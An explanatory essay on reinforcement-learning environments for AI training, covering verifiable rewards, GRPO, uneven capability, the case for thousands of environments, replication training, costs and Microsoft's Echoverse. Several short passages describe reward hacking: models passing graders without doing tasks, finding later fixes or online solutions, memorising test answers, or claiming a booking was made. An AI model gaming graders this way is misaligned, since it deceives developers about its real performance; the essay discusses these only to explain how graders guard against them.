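# Scaling reinforcement-learning environments as a remedy for uneven AI capability

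## Reinforcement-learning environments and uneven capability

A reinforcement-learning environment (RL environment) is a setting in which an AI model practises some kind of work during training. It may be a folder of program code, a simulated website or a spreadsheet. The model acts in it, a grader scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies have relied heavily on this kind of training since late 2024, and the resulting models are far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder. One proposed remedy is to build thousands more environments so that fewer skills go unpractised. A more ambitious version of the proposal holds that this variety will also produce general ability.

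### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain the model underneath its R1 system (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The resulting base model has learned a great deal of mathematics, code and general knowledge but has had no practice at carrying out tasks. Companies used to turn base models into assistants mainly by having them imitate example answers and then rewarding the answers that people preferred.

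Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check of the model's answer instead of a preference. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. On mathematics problems and instructions precise enough to check, its model received a reward only when a program verified that the answer was correct.

OpenAI had already shown the method's promise in September 2024, when *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with one try per problem. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI put more computing power into the reinforcement learning. The announcement gave almost no detail about how the training worked.

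DeepSeek filled in much of that four months later. For R1-Zero, its first version, it skipped the human example answers and applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the required format. A mathematics answer had to match a reference answer, and a program had to pass a set of test cases. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By the end of 2025, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a report on an openly released model, described RLVR as the dominant way of improving models after pretraining.

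R1-Zero's training needed automatic grading because it produced more answers than people could mark. Each step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The need for automatic grading also limits which problems the training can include. DeepSeek's reasoning problems for R1 covered mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles, but not mathematical proofs, because DeepSeek found it too difficult to determine whether a proof was correct.

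### What an environment contains

A mathematics problem barely needs an environment, since the model reads a question and writes an answer. Most office work needs one, because someone fixing software or preparing accounts has to open files, change them and see what happens. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI. They define an environment as the actions a model can take, together with the surroundings that determine what those actions do. They define a task as a prompt that sets a goal, plus a grader that scores the attempt.

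An environment can be built from a code repository with a bug in it. The builder copies the project's files as they were before anyone fixed the bug, and adds the operating system and libraries the project needs to run. The model also needs some way to act. In the INTELLECT-3 training, it could run shell commands and edit files for at most 200 turns. The prompt describes the bug. In a typical attempt, the model might search for the function responsible, change it, run the program, get an error message and make another change.

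When the model stops, the grader runs the project's tests. At least one test that failed at the start must now pass, and the tests that passed at the start must still pass, so that the model cannot succeed by fixing one feature and breaking another. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader counts as successful for a particular model at a particular point in training. The grader checks only what its tests cover, so a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

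Repository tasks can be collected in large numbers because open-source projects keep records of old bugs and fixes. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) drew 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. Each task has its own runnable setup and tests.

Most of the effort in building a simulated spreadsheet goes into the application itself. Once that works, each new task needs only some data, an instruction (such as making a pivot table of revenue by region) and a reference solution for the grader to compare against. Barber and Denain report that one such environment may hold hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly holds only one, because setting up a repository takes little work. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) connects the model to Microsoft Excel itself instead of a simulation, and provides spreadsheet tools and a place to run Python code. Each rollout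 gets its own isolated workspace, so many attempts can run at the same time without overwriting one another's files.

Researchers do not agree on what "environment" and "task" mean. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) separates the two roughly as Barber and Denain do. The environment determines where the model is and what it can do, and a task adds a goal, so one environment can support any number of tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) follows the older convention in reinforcement-learning theory of including the reward in the environment. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) defines an environment as the task description, the permitted actions and the evaluation together, so each new instruction creates a new environment.

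The number of environments depends on what counts as one. SWE-Gym has 2,438 if each runnable setup counts, but 11 if each project does. Similarly, a company with a thousand environments may have a thousand different applications, or one application with a thousand instructions. These differ greatly in variety, which the proposed remedy depends on.

### How a scored attempt changes the model

A common way to turn scores into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1. The model attempts the same task several times, and the procedure judges each rollout against the others in its group. If rollout *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

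*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at the repository bug and 2 of them pass the tests. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Other terms in the procedure keep any single update from changing the model too much.

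Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt included unnecessary steps, the update reinforces them too, and only repetition over many rollouts separates them from the useful ones.

The same arithmetic for other outcomes gives the following.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
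| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

The model learns nothing from a task in the top and bottom rows, where all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. Every reward then equals the mean, so there is no better attempt to move towards or worse one to move away from. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a more general result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the average success and the average failure. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when every attempt has the same result. Training systems therefore discard groups with identical results. *DAPO*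 (2025) describes a version of the procedure that keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed results, and the INTELLECT-3 team filtered its tasks in a similar way.

A useful task is one that the model fails often but not always. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that 64 independent rollouts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so about 73% of groups contain at least one success. With 8 rollouts, only 15% do. Consistent with this, several practitioners told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Badly matched tasks can cause a lot of waste. Bay and Yearick calculated from the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of 8 would all pass or all fail.

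Once a model fixes a bug on every attempt, it therefore learns nothing more from that bug, and the developer needs a harder one. This kind of training also has to start from something the model already does occasionally. DeepSeek says the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. If the base model never displayed a skill, every attempt in an environment for that skill would score zero, at least until easier tasks brought the skill within reach.

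### Uneven capability

Capability is uneven, or "jagged", when a model performs well on some tasks but fails on others that people find no harder. In an example from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from more than one company get it wrong, even though AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of the main university programming contest and contributed formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

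The example is real but hand-picked, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one of the models they tried had gotten wrong. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes this pattern to training. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes models as "spiking" near domains where answers are verifiable. The first reasoning models fit that description. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary writing and language tasks.

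### Coverage gaps and transfer failures

Karpathy's observation does not explain why a model fails at a particular task. One possible cause is a coverage gap, meaning that the training did not include the skill. Coverage is the share of the tasks a model is used for that its training represents, and R1's training had obvious gaps. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because they take a long time to grade, and it said this was why R1 improved only slightly on its predecessor in that area. R1 also could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because it considered an environment for tool use "not hard" to build.

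The other possibility is a transfer failure, where the model did train on something similar but the improvement did not carry over. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on tasks outside the training set. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which could work out where a photograph was taken although, by their account, nobody had explicitly trained it to. But transfer is uneven. After its reinforcement learning, R1-Zero ranked above about 80% of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but scored only 12% on Aider-Polyglot, another coding benchmark. Some of that shortfall may come from R1-Zero's generally poor instruction-following. Still, a person with that contest ranking would probably not find the second test so much harder than the first.

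R1-Zero's result shows that the two diagnoses can be hard to tell apart. A later version of the model, whose training included examples of practical software work, scored 45% on Aider-Polyglot, and the finished R1 scored 53%. Whether DeepSeek closed a coverage gap by adding the missing data or patched a transfer failure depends on whether one regards contest problems and practical coding as separate skills or as one. Some failures may fit neither diagnosis. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, and practice at counting may not help a model that cannot make out the steam.

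Coverage gaps and transfer failures call for different responses from a developer. To fix a coverage gap, the developer builds an environment for the missing skill, checks that the base model occasionally succeeds there, and trains. More environments mean fewer gaps, and the main questions are what they cost and who picks them (Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that companies pick with evaluation scores in mind). A transfer failure does not give the developer the same reason to build. A new environment will probably fix the task it contains, but if gains do not spread, each neighbouring task needs its own environment. Real work is too varied for anyone to build an environment for every task, so the fault would lie in how the model learns rather than in how much it has practised.

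More environments could also help with transfer failures. A model trained in ten environments may get by on habits specific to each one, but if it trains in a thousand, a general method might be the only workable option. Experimenters can test this by keeping some environments out of training and measuring whether performance in them improves as the number of training environments grows.

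## The argument for training on many more environments

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for building thousands of environments. They write for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and sells them to leading AI labs, so they profit if the labs agree.

Barnett and colleagues' title refers to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, the best results on a task such as translation usually came from pretraining a model on general text and then training it further on examples of that task. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat the specially trained models. Barnett and colleagues thought reinforcement learning in 2025 was still at the earlier stage, because companies trained their models in few environments and the resulting skills broke down outside training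 conditions. They predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to tasks they have never practised.

The strong claim for training on many more environments is that, beyond some amount of breadth, skill becomes general and the model does well on tasks for which nobody built an environment. The weaker claim, that more environments fill more coverage gaps, is hard to dispute. If the strong claim is true, a developer can at some point stop building environments for each new skill; otherwise, the cost keeps growing with the number of skills that customers want.

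Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated the strong claim clearly in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic wants a lot of varied data so that the model will generalize, as it did with text in pretraining, and does not build environments to teach the model every possible skill. He added that skills were already carrying over substantially from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements.

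### Four premises

The full argument rests on four premises:

1. Skills learned through reinforcement learning are brittle because the training is narrow.
2. Wide enough variety in training produces ability on new tasks.
3. Companies can manufacture that variety.
4. The result is worth what it costs.

DeepSeek's data supports part of the premise about brittleness, since R1's training was narrow. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning, 43,000 of them in mathematics or programming, plus 66,000 general requests whose answers were scored by other models. Almost all of them call for one written answer. But narrow training and brittle skills can occur together without one causing the other. If models stayed just as brittle after much broader training, the premise would be false. Testing this requires holding the total amount of training fixed and changing only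 its variety, because a model that trains in more environments usually also trains for longer.

GPT-3 is weak evidence that variety produces ability on new tasks. OpenAI had already trained its predecessor, GPT-2, on a broad sample of web text, and GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger, so its improvement may owe more to size than to breadth. Amodei used a better example, the earlier step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. In his account, generalization began when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern with a crude linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. But GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so this comparison does not isolate breadth either. For reinforcement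 learning, the premise that variety produces ability on new tasks would be false if scores in held-out environments (ones kept out of training for testing) stopped rising as the number of training environments grew. It would also be doubtful if scores rose only in held-out environments that were close copies of the training ones.

The people who trained GPT-3 could collect text that others had already written. No comparable stock of environments exists, so companies have to make them. They will fail to produce variety if the environments they can make in bulk all resemble one another, or if the most important skills can't be graded automatically. Amodei's remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to grade this way, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain that a reliable path to them existed, but less certain than he was about programming.

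Barnett and colleagues argue that computing power makes up most of the cost of training, so companies could raise reinforcement learning to the scale of pretraining, and get much better models, without substantially increasing the total. That is too optimistic as stated. Epoch AI reports Erdil's estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about 20% as much as pretraining its base model. Raising that to 100% would increase the combined cost from 1.2 to 2 times the cost of pretraining, or by two-thirds. The argument is stronger for a company that has already decided to spend that computing power on reinforcement learning, since building good environments may then add only modestly to the cost. But that premise fails if the same money would buy more progress elsewhere, such as in pretraining.

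Mechanize's later writing puts less weight on numbers. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), published two months after the first essay, predicted that labs would soon favour quality over quantity, because poor tasks waste an expensive training run. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, May 2026) described the company's approach as quality first and quantity second. On a fixed budget, more expensive tasks mean fewer of them. This is compatible with the original proposal if cheap, automatically generated tasks are so alike that a smaller hand-built set contains more variety, as Erdil and colleagues think. In that case, the number of environments is a poor measure of how far a company has carried out the proposal.

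### The estimate of 10,000 years

Barnett and colleagues measure the scale of training by the time people would need to do the same tasks. They say R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, which is 5.7 years of working day and night or 25 years at 2,000 hours a year. Writing the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on would take tens of thousands of years at normal typing speeds.

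The next step uses FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual sums and multiplications that a computer carries out in training. The authors put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. They want to reach 6 × 10²⁶, which is comparable to what companies spent on pretraining the most advanced models at the time. This is a thousandfold increase:

5.7 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) ≈ 6,000 years.

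The calculation assumes that each minute of human task time will continue to use the same amount of computing power. If developers had the model make four times as many attempts at each task, 1,500 years of tasks would use the same budget. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how the number of attempts will change, and they round the answer to 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. They compare this with the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game *GTA V*. The estimate measures the work the model would do and is a poor guide to how long people would need to build the environments, because a builder might set up a month-long task in a day or spend a week on a task that takes an hour.

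Both inputs about R1 are too high. The 600,000 items in *DeepSeek-R1* are worked examples for the model to imitate, which DeepSeek collected after a first round of reinforcement learning. About a third of them are programming examples. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different problems. Erdil's compute estimate came with a cost of about $1 million, but DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1-Zero at $202,000. If computing power falls in proportion to cost, R1-Zero used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

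| | Barnett and colleagues' inputs | R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 600,000 | 208,000 |
| Task time at five minutes each | 5.7 years | 2.0 years |
| Computing power | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Increase needed to reach 6 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times | about 5,000 times |
| Task time needed | about 6,000 years | about 10,000 years |

The errors largely cancel out, and the close match with the original rounded figure is luck. If the calculation used only the 80,000 reasoning problems in DeepSeek's list of prompts, the answer would be about 3,800 years. The order of magnitude is still reasonable.

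A bigger difficulty is that the calculation starts from a fixed amount of computing power and works out how much practice would use it up, which doesn't show how much practice makes skill general. Barnett and colleagues nevertheless say that robust, general performance requires tens of thousands of years of experience. That could be right, but they have no measurements to support it. The threshold could be much lower, or it might not exist.

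### Replication training

Writing thousands of years' worth of tasks from scratch would be too expensive, so Barnett and colleagues propose making them from existing software, which is abundant, as text was for pretraining. In this approach, called replication training, the model has to rebuild a program so that it behaves exactly like the original.

A builder might begin with a command-line tool that encrypts files. The builder writes a detailed specification of what the tool does and keeps the original as a reference. The model writes its own version from the specification. The grader then gives both versions the same inputs, and the model earns the reward if the outputs match. Nobody has to work out the correct outputs by hand, because the original program supplies them. The proposal is to start with obscure encryption and hashing tools (a hashing tool turns a file into a short fingerprint)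 and move on to websites, professional software and games.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR, tests models on tasks of this kind using 25 target programs. Its design shows the precautions a builder has to take. The model receives documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program but cannot read its source code or use the internet. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average, since a model that saw all of them could pass by storing a table of the right answers. Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, so the model's version cannot call it.

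One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen gotree's code in pretraining, although models also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark counts them as failures because it requires a program to pass every test. If training used the same rule, the model would learn nothing from a large program when every attempt contained at least one small mistake. A builder can give partial credit for the share of tests passed, or start with programs small enough that the model sometimes gets them completely right. With partial credit, though, the model may learn to pass the easy tests and neglect the hard ones.

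Barnett and colleagues chose replication because they think it exercises skills that models lacked in 2025. A model has to read long instructions carefully, follow them accurately, and detect and recover from its early mistakes. The largest programs would also require it to maintain the quality of its work through a project that would take a person months, without stopping at something that only looks finished. None of these skills is specific to encryption or even to programming, so they hope the training will carry over.

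Barnett and colleagues concede several limits to replication training. Good tests still take a lot of engineering, and programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly, except in cases such as moving old software to a new system. The model also starts with a precise specification, whereas in ordinary work much of the difficulty is finding out what the customer wants. They doubt that the method will lead to the full automation of labour, because even a sophisticated AI programmer may not be competent at high-level management or at planning outside software, and they describe it as a bridge to whatever comes next. This fits poorly with their talk of "task-agnostic" performance, since they have given reasons to expect general skill only within software.

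### New tasks and new rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, give an academic version of the strong claim. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers definitions and arguments instead of new experiments. They define an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run:

*E* = (*S*, *A*, *T*, *O*, Ω, *Y*).

Here *S* is the set of possible states and *A* is the set of actions available to the model. *T* determines how an action changes the state. *O* and Ω describe what the model can observe, and *Y* is the feedback it gets, such as an error message or a test result. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a check for success to the environment without changing its rules.

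A developer who already has a spreadsheet environment could collect more attempts at the same pivot table, add new tasks, such as drawing a chart, or change the rules. The new version might replace the menus with typed commands, apply edits only after a save, hide every cell outside a small window, or return an error code instead of an explanation. Zhang and colleagues use the term "environment scaling" only for changes to the rules. They argue that more attempts and more tasks make a model competent under one set of rules. When the rules keep changing, a fixed routine stops working, and the model has to learn from experience how each new environment behaves. This is a plausible mechanism for the strong claim, because the skill of working out unfamiliar rules could be useful anywhere.

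They also propose a way to tell whether two environments really differ. Let *z* be a record of what the model observes, what it does and what feedback it gets. The distance between environments *E* and *E*′ over *H* steps is

*d*(*E*, *E*′) = sup over π of *D*( *P*(*z*₁…*z*_H | π, *E*), *P*(*z*₁…*z*_H | π, *E*′) ),

where π is a way of behaving, *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and "sup" picks out the behaviour that reveals the largest difference. If the distance is zero, no behaviour under consideration can tell the environments apart, and the second adds nothing new for the model however different its code is. Zhang and colleagues apply a similarly strict standard to existing projects. They class Infinite Web, which generates websites, as a way of adding tasks, on the grounds that its checks cover only what particular tasks need.

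Replication training seems to vary mainly the goal. The model can use the same terminal and editor for every program, and the feedback always depends on matching outputs. If Zhang and colleagues are right, copying a thousand programs would make a model a better programmer but would do much less to prepare it for unfamiliar interfaces. They and the advocates of replication training both want thousands of environments, but they disagree, at least implicitly, about how those environments should differ.

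The formal part of the paper does not establish that varying the rules will work. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that a general agent needs high average performance across many environments, and that training to maximize performance in one may not produce it. But this only means that training under one set of rules may not be enough. A model could train under a thousand sets of rules, learn a separate routine for each, and fail on the next.

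Zhang and colleagues concede that a company whose product always runs in the same stable application may get most of the benefit from adding tasks, and that careful human design is often the quickest way to a good environment. They also discuss the worry that a model will learn the quirks of artificial environments and fail on real platforms. They answer that real platforms rarely let a researcher change one rule while keeping the others fixed. That is a good reason to use artificial environments for research, but it does not show that models trained in them will work on real platforms.

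### Whether better environments would cause a jump

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in September 2025 that a "GPT-3 moment", which suggests a sudden improvement, was unlikely. His *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) is a response to people who blamed poor environments for the limited gains from reinforcement learning so far and expected a burst of progress once companies had good ones.

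Greenblatt agreed that environments would improve and that this would matter. But he thought companies had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that this was already responsible for a substantial part of the progress in that period. Anyone who extends the trend line is therefore already counting on more such improvements. Many advances seem big enough to break the trend to the people working on them, but the trend is the combined effect of these advances, and progress would slow without them. He counted perhaps two real breaks in about 20 years: deep learning at substantial scale, and possibly generative pretraining from GPT-1 onwards.

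One possible reply is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the gain was still to come. Greenblatt answered that the extra effort would have to be taken from other work that was probably almost as productive. He accepted that he would be wrong if environments proved a much better use of that effort, but saw little public evidence for this. Another reply is that AI systems will soon build good environments themselves. He expected this to happen gradually, since models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone.

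Greenblatt's objection concerns only the speed of progress, so it doesn't refute either the weak or the strong claim. He thought companies could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. In a comment under the post, he agreed with Mechanize that spending per environment should rise, though he thought its forecast was too high by a factor of perhaps ten or more. The weakness of his argument is that almost any advance can be counted as part of the trend after the fact. It is most useful as a warning against adding the benefits of better environments to a forecast that already includes them.

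Progress was then faster than he expected. In the 2025 post he extrapolated that in three years AI systems would complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he estimated that models had already reached that level by March 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He thought they could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human between a month and several years. He had expected this task length to be about 4 times greater than on METR's standard set of tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times greater. He also found models especially good at replicating software, the kind of work that Barnett and colleagues had bet on.

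Still, Greenblatt attributed the surprise mainly to how easy the tasks were to check, not to a leap in the quality of environments. Companies can train more effectively on tasks that are easy to check, and a model working on one can write its own tests and keep fixing its program until it passes them. On harder-to-check work, he saw much slower improvement in what he calls taste, meaning sound judgement when the right choice is not obvious. He suspected that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that it transfers poorly between domains. If he is right, the evidence so far supports the weak claim better than the strong one, although he was reporting an impression from his own projects, not the result of a controlled test.

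## How environments are built, what they cost and how they fail

The case for thousands of environments depends on companies being able to build varied ones. A copy of a holiday-rental booking site is a useful example, because vendors sell such copies and Microsoft has described in detail how it built one.

### From an idea to a usable task

The builder starts by choosing a kind of work that customers value and a grader can check. Mathematics and coding came first. By early 2026, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said labs care most about what is valuable and what they can quantify, which limits variety from the start.

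The model cannot practise on the real booking site. *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research paper by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, explains that every attempt would change a real account and nobody could reset the site between attempts. Real sites also block heavy automated traffic and hide the database that would show whether a booking went through.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that vendors hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. A copy can look right and still be useless. If a booking page lets a visitor choose three guests but never stores the number, every attempt to book for three will fail. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many environments are bad because vendors often have an AI throw together a buggy website.

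Software engineers build the application, and experts such as doctors, lawyers or accountants, hired through contracting firms, usually write the tasks, the expected solutions and the criteria for reward. On a booking site, a task might be to reserve the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for three people on certain dates. The grader could look for a confirmation message on the screen, but it is safer to check the database for a reservation with the right flat, dates and number of guests. For work with no single right answer, such as a set of slides, the experts can write a rubric that a model uses to grade the result.

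The grader can take longer to build than the rest of an environment. At Mechanize, one engineer takes each task from idea to finished grader in about a week, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). Most of that week goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

Coding tasks are easier to produce in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the pipeline kept a change only if the project's tests confirmed that it fixed something. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number. Another method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each project by having a model add bugs to working code. Both methods produce many tasks, but in nearly all of them the goal is to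 repair a program until its tests pass.

Next, the builder has a current model attempt each task many times to measure the pass rate. A rate of zero may mean that the task is very hard or that it is impossible. One founder checked by having another person attempt the task without seeing the answer. Some tasks with a zero pass rate are worth keeping because they may become learnable later in training. One interviewee suggested mixing them with tasks that the model passes 5% and 30% of the time. A researcher also wanted the tasks to resemble one another and use common skills. That probably makes learning smoother, but it reduces the variety that the strong claim requires.

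The builder also has to look for ways the model could cheat. In a code repository, the model might find a later version of the project that already contains the fix, or look up the solution online. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking.

The lab may drop the booking site's tasks once they become easy, but it can keep using the site. Kourabi and Patel say that labs buy website replicas once, reuse them for later models, and use records of old attempts in other stages of training.

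### Prices and computing costs

Barber and Denain collected most of the available prices from people who buy or sell environments. The figure for an ordinary website replica comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| A replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
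| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

These figures are rough, and the $300,000 came from a single interviewee, but they show how much fidelity can add to the cost. If each application supported 300 tasks, the ordinary replica would add $67 to the cost of each task and the close copy would add $1,000.

The interviewees said quality control was the main bottleneck, and money does not remove it. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they are not submitting answers written by a language model. One founder said their company could earn more if it produced tasks faster at the quality its customers required.

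A lab also pays for the computing power that the model uses while it attempts the task. Erdil and colleagues estimated this at $2,400 per task:

500,000 tokens per rollout × $15 per million tokens = $7.50

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues used this price because a lab that uses its computers for training gives up the chance to sell that output. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for 2026. In August 2025 they were seeing about 100,000 tokens per rollout, which puts the cost at $480 over the life of a task.

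From this, Mechanize predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the computing cost much lower, at $0.10 to $1 per rollout, or $10 to $1,000 per task with 100 to 1,000 rollouts. Mechanize assumed 64 rollouts for each of 5 uses, and the total of 320 is within Greenblatt's range, so the two disagree almost entirely about the cost of one rollout. Greenblatt expected labs to include many smaller tasks that need less reasoning, and pointed out that customers may pay three times what the computing power costs. A reader of Redwood Research's blog thought his estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

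About half a year after Mechanize's forecast, Barber and Denain heard prices that were mostly below a few thousand dollars. Erdil and colleagues are probably right that a very cheap task is a false economy, but it doesn't follow that a lab should spend as much on the task as on the computing power. The right ratio depends on how much a better task improves the model, which neither Erdil and colleagues nor Greenblatt had measured.

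### What 10,000 years of tasks would cost

The following is only an illustration. Suppose a company wanted the 10,000 years of task time that Barnett and colleagues propose, divided into tasks that would each take a person eight hours. Their estimate counts years of working day and night, so the total is about 87.7 million hours:

87.7 million hours ÷ 8 hours ≈ 11 million tasks.

The tasks would cost about $2 billion at $200 each and about $22 billion at $2,000 each. Running them, which Mechanize estimates at $2,400 per task, would add $26 billion. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

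The lower price is probably unrealistic for tasks this long, though it seems affordable for a large lab. Labour is a bigger problem. If every task took an engineer a week to build, as at Mechanize, 11 million tasks would take about 220,000 engineers a year. Longer tasks would help because the company would need fewer of them. If each task took a person a month (160 hours) to complete, about 550,000 tasks would be enough, and they would cost $11 billion even at $20,000 each.

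These numbers give builders a reason to generate environments automatically. Greenblatt expected builders to work in batches, with one piece of engineering producing many similar environments. Erdil and colleagues object that cheap tasks are too alike, and the same objection applies to these batches. An automatic pipeline therefore has to produce environments that work and that differ from one another.

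### Automatic generation in Echoverse

In Microsoft's Echoverse, which Pandya and colleagues published in July 2026, AI agents do most of the work of building environments, while people write the first scenarios and supervise. One of these environments is EchoStay, a rental-booking site with 3,700 listings from a public dataset.

The agents expand the scenarios into a specification, and then into claims that software can check, such as that a visitor can set the number of guests and that the reservation records it. Some agents write the database, the server and the web pages. Others operate the finished site through a browser, inspect the database and report which claims are false. A third set of agents sorts the faults by cause, and repair agents fix them. The site goes to the next stage only when at least 95% of the claims hold and no serious fault remains.

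Agents then write tasks about listings that exist in the database. For each task, a checking agent reads the site's code and tries the interface to make sure the task is possible. This is better than keeping only the tasks a strong model can solve, which would remove the hardest ones.

Each attempt runs on its own copy of the database. For a booking task, the grader compares the database before and after the attempt and looks for the required change. For a question, the grader compares the model's answer with one from the database. A language model makes the final comparison, so that $288 counts as correct when the exact amount is $287.62. This grading model does not receive the tested model's account of what it did, so a model cannot earn the reward just by claiming to have made the booking.

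Pandya and colleagues built twelve environments in this way. Ten are applications for work such as email, banking and health billing. The other two each drill a single skill, either choosing dates on a calendar or using nested search filters, across at least 100 differently designed pages.

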